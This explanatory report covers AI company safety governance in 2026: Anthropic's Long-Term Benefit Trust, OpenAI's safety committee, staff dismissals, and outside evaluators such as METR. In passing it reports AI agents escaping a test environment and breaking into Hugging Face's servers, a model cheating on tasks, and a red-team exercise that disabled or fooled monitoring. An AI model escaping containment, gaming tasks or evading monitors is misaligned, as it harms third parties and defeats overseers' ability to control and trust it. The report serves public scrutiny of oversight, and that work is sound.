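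Anthropic promises to protect employees from retaliation if they report breaches, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. These promises help, but they come from the same employer that might retaliate. Anonymity also has limits, because a detailed complaint about a dangerous test result may identify its author if only a few people have seen the result.

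### The break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent one. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI divided this work among existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The *Financial Times* first reported the change, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

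OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. On 18 August a spokesperson told TNW that the leaders of the company's research on cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody disputes that OpenAI had given the work to senior staff in existing teams, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call the change.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's technical advances called for "more robust" safeguards and that the new structure would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", as quoted in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. There is a reasonable case for this because, as TNW points out, a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on, whereas a specialist who sits with the engineers can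 get a problem fixed.

The main objection is that no single team now sees all the risks together, which matters because they interact. According to OpenAI's framework, a model with strong hacking skills that can also work alone for long periods might get past the company's monitoring, which would make every other danger harder to track. Specialists who each assess one area could miss such a combination. The Safety Advisory Group can still assess the risks together, but only from the evidence that others send it.

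Critics also objected to the timing, because in the same month OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to appear efficient. CTech cites an anonymous source who described growing anxiety that OpenAI was not focused enough.

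About a week after the reorganisation, OpenAI restricted its work on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical rating. The company could evidently still act on a warning, which counts against the most pessimistic interpretation of the reorganisation. The reorganisation changed who prepares the evidence. Under the framework, the advisory group assessed that evidence and the leadership decided, so TNW overstates what the company lost when it writes that the old team "owned that call".

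It also continued a pattern of short tenures. Dylan Scandinaro had led the team for about five months when OpenAI moved him to work on AI that improves itself. OpenAI had reassigned an earlier head, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024, and Mądry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in spring 2025. Candela described his move as a return to hands-on work, so executives may not have forced it. But a few months is little time for anyone to build the standing to resist a chief executive.

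### The dismissals of October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three did work that informs decisions about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Wang helped lead the company's safety-case programme, and Balesni worked on tests of whether models behave as intended. Korbak had investigated why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor.

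OpenAI called the conduct of the three safety researchers it fired a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company gave no more details, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the researchers' claims that OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outsiders, and that its stated reasons were pretexts. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

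Korbak was the technical point of contact at OpenAI for METR, the evaluator that the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He also says that talking to METR was his job.

The two accounts are partly compatible. An employee can share something they should not have while trying to make a model safer, and OpenAI has good reason to control details that could help an attacker. But an outside investigator learns a lot from employees willing to explain what went wrong. If those employees cannot tell which conversations might get them fired, they will say less, even if OpenAI was right about these three.

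In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni similarly argue that if conduct that was normal a month earlier is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. They addressed their letter to the Safety Advisory Group, the board's safety committee and the Mission Advisory Council. The Safety Advisory Group could do little for them because OpenAI's leadership appointed its members.

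OpenAI could reduce the doubt by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an outside evaluator. It could also require that any dismissal of safety staff first be reviewed by someone who does not report to the chief executive. Without such a review, the leadership can dismiss the people responsible for warning it about dangerous models.

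## Mission trusts and board safety committees

A safety officer who objects to a release needs someone above the chief executive to act on the objection. In an ordinary company, that is the board of directors, which shareholders elect. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given some of this authority to people whose job is to protect a public mission. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors. OpenAI operates under a nonprofit foundation, whose board has a Safety and Security Committee with the power to stop a release.

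The Trust has a great deal of power over who sits on Anthropic's board, but much less over deciding whether a particular model is safe. OpenAI's committee has direct power over releases.

### The trustees

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may sacrifice some profit for the public good. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company thought this was not enough. The law permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public if they neglect it. Anthropic designed the Trust to give directors a reason to balance profit and the public interest properly at "key junctures", when a decision would have consequences far beyond the company.

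The Trust has five seats. Trustees own no shares in Anthropic, take none of its profits and are paid only for their time and service, as the company said when former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined in June 2026. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Trustees serve one-year terms, so each depends on the others for reappointment every year.

Four of the trust's seats were occupied in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and member of a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security, joined Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke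 that month.

None of the four is known mainly for research on AI safety. The original trustees in 2023 included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who left the following year to work for the US government's AI safety institute. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That is a fair description, and the lack of safety expertise matters more for some decisions than for others. A former central banker has relevant experience of deciding under uncertainty while powerful interests object, but that experience is little help in working out whether a model's low test score reflects a lack of ability or a refusal to answer.

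### Control of the board

Anthropic's share filing confirms that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors through a single special share, which carries no right to the company's profits. The co-founders' special share gives them the deciding vote on the remaining directors. Together, the Trust and the co-founders can therefore choose the entire board, and ordinary shareholders generally cannot affect the result.

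In practice the Trust's majority has been less secure. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, described the seven-seat board as it stood on 7 October, before the company sold shares to the public:

| Who elects the seats | Seats | Directors in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
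| Common shareholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Preferred shareholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |

The vacancy began in May, when Jay Kreps resigned. His departure left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The company's charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so if the two groups had split over a release, he could have decided it. Directors do not necessarily vote in blocs, and the Trust was free to fill the seat. But the Trust's appointees had lacked a majority for about five months, in a year when Anthropic released several frontier models.

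The board's chair, Daniela Amodei, is also an insider, as she is Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from the usual requirement that most directors be independent. The Trust's right to choose most of the directors is therefore the main assurance that the board can stand up to management.

Even with every seat filled, electing directors is a slow way to influence a decision about a model. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the executives against it and try to persuade the directors. If that failed, they could replace their directors with others who might overrule the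 chief executive. But a release can follow the first warning within weeks, as Astra's did, and a trust that needed new directors would struggle to intervene in that time.

The threat of removal may still influence directors long before anyone carries it out. The charter that loops examined also required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. That would give the trustees time to object to a step that might be impossible to undo, but the notice requirement does not let them veto it.

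### Who can change the Trust's powers

The Trust's independence depends on how easily someone could take its powers away. Before the share sale, Anthropic's charter gave other shareholders no way to override the Trust. Converting its special share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several shareholder classes.

Besides the charter, the Trust operates under a trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. When the company announced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A separate voting agreement was also unpublished. loops suggested that it might limit whom the Trust may appoint, which an outsider could not rule out without reading it.

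The 2026 filing added another class of stock, which Anthropic issues to employees other than the co-founders and which carries votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the Trust. If enough insiders agree, they can therefore get rid of it, which outside investors cannot easily do.

This protects the Trust from a hostile investor who wants faster releases. It offers less protection in a dispute with Anthropic's own leadership, which is where the Trust would matter most. If the trustees tried to stop a release that the founders and most of the staff wanted, those people would have the votes to overrule them. Many Anthropic employees joined because they care about safety and might side with the trustees, but they also own shares, so a long delay could cost them a lot of money.

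The balance will shift toward the Trust if the founders leave. According to Lichtenberg, the founders' special share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, while the Trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that. The Trust's authority will therefore be greatest at some unknown future date, but Anthropic is already making difficult determinations.

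### The Trust's part in a determination

The Trust gets its powers over particular determinations from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, not from its special share. These powers are usually weak. The main exception is that the Trust can veto a decision to go ahead when marginal risk plays a major role in that decision.

The wording of this exception does not make clear when the Trust must approve a decision. If Anthropic judges that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and relies even "partly" on marginal risk to justify continuing, its report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what the company has done to encourage regulation. The Trust's approval is needed only if marginal risk plays a "major" role. Anthropic does not define "major", and its policy leaves judgment calls about interpretation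 to the Responsible Scaling Officer. That officer is one of the two people who approve the decision, and would therefore also judge whether it needs the Trust's consent.

Another weakness is that a model could be on sale before the trustees vote on a risk report that covers it. The Trust approves risk reports, but Anthropic does not publish one with each release. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the approval rule mentions only the risk report. Refusing approval after release would mean withdrawing a product that customers already use, which is much harder than delaying one.

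On 29 April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust three further rights. The Trust can require Anthropic to commission an outside review of all or part of a risk report. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the outside reviewers it selects. The Trust also receives regular briefings on training plans, tests of dangerous abilities, safeguards and risk analyses.

The right to request a review is the most valuable of these, because it lets the trustees get expert advice from people other than those whose decision they are checking. The review can be public or private, and the reviewers must assess whether the report's evidence and reasoning are good enough. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for Anthropic to choose friendly ones, although the trustees can only accept or reject the reviewers Anthropic proposes.

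The Trust can also trigger a compulsory review. Anthropic must commission one when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. The Trust can decide for itself that too much is missing, even if the executives and the board disagree, but only the company can decide that the model has crossed the threshold.

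Outside advice may still arrive too late. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, and their comments may take another month. The company hopes to finish outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, but it has not yet promised to. Trustees who have to approve a report could wait for the reviewers, but they would have to resist pressure to decide sooner.

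| Power of the Trust | Source | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Elect and remove most directors | Charter | Slow; founders and employees together can overrule the Trust |
| Approve or refuse a risk report | Safety framework | Only if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Request an outside review | Safety framework | Reviewers can criticise but cannot block |
| Approve the reviewers | Safety framework | The company selects the candidates |
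| Receive regular briefings | Safety framework | The company prepares them |

The board can change the safety framework after consulting the Trust but without its agreement, which weakens every power that comes from the framework. In principle, a board could remove the Trust's veto shortly before the Trust was due to use it. The Trust could respond by replacing directors, so its power over the board protects its other powers, but only if the trustees act quickly and all their seats are filled.

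### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's former board is the best-known example of directors with a public mission confronting a chief executive. In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and the nonprofit's board owed its duty to the mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. On 17 November four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Their only public explanation was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

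Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board. It learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Within three days it had offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, who had resigned as OpenAI's president in protest. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board stepped down. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the removal.

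The staff had financial as well as personal reasons to want Altman back. OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

The directors used their legal authority to dismiss their chief executive, but they lost because the staff could leave and Microsoft could give them money and computers to continue the same work elsewhere. If the board had pressed on, it would have controlled a company with few employees left. The directors also gave employees almost no evidence for judging the decision, which made the removal easy to see as arbitrary.

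The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman is an imperfect guide to a dispute over a dangerous model. A review by the law firm WilmerHale found that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Employees who would fight to keep a popular leader may still accept a month's delay to a product, especially if the board can point to a worrying test result.

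Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If Toner is right, the directors could not have relied on management's account when judging whether a model was ready. A board in that position needs its own access to test results and to the people who produced them. Otherwise it may not discover the problem until it has lost confidence in the chief executive, whose dismissal is the most disruptive remedy it has.

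### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. In September it removed Altman from the committee and made Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, the chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Unlike Anthropic's Trust, the committee has a technical expert in charge.

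The committee's strongest powers date from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The company turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charities and could have challenged the plan in court. They let it proceed after OpenAI made commitments about how the foundation would control the company.

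The undertakings place the committee under the foundation, not the company's own board. The committee oversees safety and security in the development and release of models, and it can require further safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. This goes beyond the Preparedness Framework, under which the committee reviews decisions and the full board can reverse them. Halting a model that has crossed no threshold is particularly useful when the framework did not anticipate the danger.

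OpenAI also promised that the committee's chair would sit on the foundation's board but not on the company's. The chair may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors, including any additional information about safety. This reduces the risk that management will brief the company's directors fully and the committee only selectively, but it does not help if management withholds information from both.

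Another undertaking requires the directors of OpenAI's business to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and not the financial interests of shareholders. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of the public, so they can consider the revenue that a delay would cost. OpenAI's rule is stricter and addresses the conflict of interest more directly, but it is hard to enforce because a director can describe a decision motivated by revenue as good for the mission. For example, OpenAI could argue that it needs money from a new model to pay for safety research.

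The committee is less separate from the business than its place in the foundation suggests. When the restructuring took effect, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the other committee members were helping to run the business whose releases they might have to stop. Unlike Anthropic's Trust, which has no such stake in Anthropic, the foundation also owned about 26% of its company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It intends to use that wealth for charitable work, so halting an important model could reduce the money available for its programmes.

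OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, which will make this conflict more visible. Once the shares trade, the foundation can see within hours how much a halted release has cost it. Public shareholders will also have reason to complain about a committee that can halt releases without considering their losses.

OpenAI's arrangement has stronger backing from public officials than Anthropic's. Two elected officials negotiated the undertakings, and OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in governance. Neither official judges models, but someone outside the company has standing to object if OpenAI tries to weaken the committee. Anthropic's board can rewrite the safety framework that contains the Trust's veto without the agreement of any such outsider.

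### What is known about the use of these powers

The Trust has used its power to choose people. It appointed Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board in April 2026, and its trustees selected Bernanke and Stubbs as fellow trustees.

There is, however, no public record of the Trust using its powers over determinations, whether by approving or refusing a risk report because of marginal risk, requesting an outside review, rejecting a proposed reviewer or removing a director over safety.

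The outside-review rules may soon matter more. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If that refers to the threshold for automated AI research, a heavily redacted risk report on the model would require review by outsiders the Trust had approved.

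OpenAI's committee has a similarly thin record. In 2024 it reviewed the safety criteria for releasing o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. There is no public evidence that it has ever halted or delayed a model. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether it had done so, because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

The powers may still work. Executives who expect a veto may strengthen the safeguards before asking for approval, in which case an effective committee would rarely need to refuse. A committee can also object in private and leave the company to announce the delay. In July 2025, Altman postponed the release of a model whose weights anyone would be able to download, saying that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests. The announcement would probably have looked much the same whether the executives or the committee had asked for the extra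 tests.

Outsiders would also see no recorded vetoes from a powerless committee. Its members might accept whatever the executives told them, or avoid a confrontation they expected to lose. The absence of vetoes is therefore very weak evidence about whether a committee has power.

Each body could easily provide better evidence by publishing each year how many determinations it examined, how often it asked for more evidence, and how often a release changed as a result. It could do this without identifying models or describing vulnerabilities. A long run of reviews with no requests for changes would be concerning, particularly at a company that admits its test results are becoming harder to interpret.

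### Independence and its costs

Anthropic's trustees have better financial incentives than anyone inside the company. They lose no money if a release is delayed, while a reckless release could damage reputations they built elsewhere. This protection matters more now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. The company will probably spend its first years on the stock market asking investors to be patient while it spends billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Unlike executives, the trustees will not have to answer to those investors every quarter.

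That independence also leaves trustees and committee members distant from the work. Shah and Fontaine each run another organisation, and Kolter has a university post. People in their position cannot follow a model's development day to day or read every test record, so they depend on a company's staff to notice a problem, consider it important and include it in a briefing. Even an honest team can leave out a result because it seemed minor at the time.

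The advice safety staff give executives could help the trustees if they saw all of it. The trustees already see employees' criticisms of each risk report, but they would learn more if they could question those employees without a manager present and hire a few technical advisers who answered only to the trustees. The April 2026 right to request outside reviews helps somewhat, but a review starts from a report the company has already written.

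Even if these people had more time and better advice, the source of their authority would still be in question. Anthropic's trustees choose their successors, and so do the directors of OpenAI's foundation. This keeps investors from packing either body with allies, but it also lets members keep choosing people who share their assumptions, with no one outside to correct them. The people who would be harmed if a dangerous model were mistakenly cleared have no say in who is chosen, while Anthropic, which would benefit from the clearance, is consulted about new trustees.

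Membership also affects how much risk the public bears. A trustee who believes a careful company must stay at the frontier will find arguments from marginal risk persuasive, while one who thinks the race is reckless will not. Both could be honest and well informed. When Anthropic's trustees fill a vacancy, they currently decide which of these views will be represented on the Trust.

The Trust has at least one regular opportunity to address the public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, measures the company against five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice backed by law. The report contains about twelve pages of assessment by the company, followed by about two pages of closing commentary from the Trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to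 take the company's progress "on faith".

An annual commentary lets the trustees criticise Anthropic without using a veto or dismissing a director. But it is poorly suited to a disputed release, because the model may have been in use for months by the time the commentary appears. It is also part of a company publication and covers the company's work as a whole. The trustees would help outsiders more if they published their own short statement whenever they approved a risk report, giving their reasons and any disagreement among them. The White House accord that calls for board safety committees could ask every company for the same kind of statement, so that committee members would have to sign a judgment about a particular model.

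## Third-party evaluators and auditors

Trustees and board committees learn most of what they know about a model from the company that built it. Outside organisations can give them and the public a second opinion.

An evaluator tests the model, for example by trying to make it plan a cyberattack or get past its safeguards. A reviewer reads the company's risk report and judges whether the evidence supports its conclusions. An auditor checks the company's claims and practices against a standard, and may certify that the company complies. One organisation can do more than one of these jobs. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

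None of these roles now carries the power to stop a release. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it thinks they are warranted, and Anthropic can go ahead over a reviewer's objections. For now, outsiders can affect a release only by persuading someone inside the company or by making a bad decision embarrassing. Certification could most naturally carry a veto, because a government could forbid the sale of an uncertified model. Some proposed laws would have independent verification organisations certify models or developers. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028.

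### How access limits a verdict

Anyone can test a model that is on sale. Such tests can show that the model is able to do something dangerous, but they are poor evidence that it is unable to, since it may refuse tasks it could do. A company can solve that problem by giving evaluators a version without refusal training. Even then, evaluators learn little about how the company uses the model internally, how it trained the model, or which test results it left out of its report.

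Private information from Anthropic changed METR's conclusions when it reviewed Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. METR first had a significant objection to how little Anthropic disclosed about the scan, but considered it minor after Anthropic privately explained the results. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, which staff then checked by hand. METR also learned privately of flaws in a test of whether Opus could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The flaws meant the model was probably less capable than reported, but they also made METR expect more undetected mistakes elsewhere. Someone who read only the public report would have worried too much about this test result and placed too much trust in others.

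It also matters when evaluators get access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside a company long before customers see it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it has been preparing to work as an embedded evaluator, but the break-in is good evidence for the argument.

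In a June progress report, METR (2026) described how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the company's monitoring by playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. METR could not have established either point by testing through a public interface.

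### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how far to trust it. Its many co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
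| AAL-1 | Mostly information the company provides | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold up, assuming that information is sound | Best current practice; proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Whether the company as a whole is managing its risks, as well as how particular systems behave | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
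| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions than at AAL-2 | The same across the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, without excluding serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose a deceptive company | All of this, and that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

For a threshold determination, an AAL-1 auditor could confirm that the test results a company handed over support its finding, but not that the company had handed over every result. Audits at the levels now achievable are therefore much better at catching honest mistakes than fraud. They would still be useful, since overconfidence and badly designed tests may well be more common in AI companies than deliberate lies.

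An audit can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding would no longer hold. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already announced.

### METR's reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

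METR examined Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 twice in the first half of 2026. The first examination, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), concerned the risk that the model would, on its own, take harmful actions that later contributed to a catastrophe. METR read the full report, including five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also saw a draft of an internal critique and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

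METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had two major objections to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic relied heavily on simulated situations to show that Opus was well behaved, without studying in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. It also had little evidence of an upper limit on what Opus could do alone. METR itself found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's assessment.

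The second examination, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covered the employee survey behind Anthropic's finding that Opus had not crossed its research threshold. Anthropic had said that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but METR found that this was not quite accurate. Five employees had first given answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify what they meant. One never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that person as a no.

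The wording of the survey was a bigger problem. The lowest option was "Unlikely", defined as anything under 50%. An employee who thought there was a 45% chance that Opus could soon replace a junior researcher would have ticked the same box as one who thought it almost impossible. The survey also asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged low answers. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but it had received only summaries of the conversations with them.

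METR also questioned the use of full automation as the threshold. Ruling it out did not rule out the danger, because progress could accelerate enormously if AI carried out all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the direction of research.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low because its own tests suggested that Opus could not do the work, and because the model had been on sale for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion.

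A reviewer who had to approve the model before release could not have relied on those months of public use. METR wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and might have raised some of its objections to "critical". METR's agreement with the verdict is therefore weak support for letting Anthropic make such decisions on similar evidence. The company seems to have reached the right answer about Opus, but it could have relied on the same survey to clear a model that had crossed the threshold.

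The reviews improved Anthropic's reports. After the company revised its sabotage report, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR also expected Anthropic to correct the account of the survey. But these changes were to the documents, and customers had already been using the model for weeks when Anthropic made them.

### The disagreement over the August risk report

In November 2026, METR came closer to disputing a determination. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

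Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from one of the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

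The public statement may have been literally true, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers could not tell how close the estimate was to the threshold. An outsider with access to the private report could tell them, which is perhaps the strongest argument for outside review.

METR also made its own measurement. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main benchmark estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Even with unusually good access, METR could not say for certain whether the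 true figure was above or below two, so somebody still had to decide how to treat the uncertainty.

The public cannot check METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, particularly for anyone who wants the AI race to slow down, but the redactions leave outsiders having to trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

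Anthropic's mission trust did not ask METR to do this work. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the Trust had not requested an outside review of the August report and recommends that it request one next time.

### Outside scrutiny of OpenAI and Google

Anthropic's risk reports have been reviewed claim by claim, but no comparable review of an OpenAI or Google risk assessment appears to have been published. The nearest equivalent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might escape their control. It said that, apart from cases noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The study did not address whether any company was right to release a particular model.

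OpenAI has allowed narrower outside work. METR reviewed the methods of OpenAI's danger tests for gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations and what OpenAI had done about them. In 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release and investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

This uneven scrutiny can make the more open company look worse. The public knows about the faults in Anthropic's survey because Anthropic let METR see the questions. A rival that relied on an equally poor survey and kept it private would have avoided the criticism. As long as outside review is voluntary, companies have some reason to allow less of it.

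### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access close to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement in September 2026 and wants other frontier companies to adopt it. The White House accord that Anthropic signed that month contains a looser pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators who will be able to observe a model during training, follow decisions about it and speak directly to staff. They can also report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this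 work.

In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and holding early talks with Hugging Face, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR may publish its conclusions without Anthropic's permission. This is an improvement on the spring, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either review of Opus 4.6. Anthropic never used that veto, and the only change it obtained was to the wording of one minor objection in the sabotage review. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.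 For its November publications, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended heavily on it.

These powers concern what evaluators can see and publish. Anthropic has not given evaluators a vote on releases, and it says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. If METR warned that a model had crossed a threshold, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would still decide whether it had.

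Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. A bank that ignores its supervisor faces a regulator with legal powers, but a company that ignores METR faces only bad publicity. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR told the public something in its November publications that Anthropic's own report had obscured. But Gyges is right about authority, which matters because a company is most likely to withdraw access when an evaluator has found something serious.

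### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

METR does well on Anthropic's standard of financial independence. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it assesses.

METR also depends on those companies for access, without which it cannot do its most valuable work. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not get access next time. This pressure resembles an accountant's fear of losing a client, even though the companies do not pay the evaluator.

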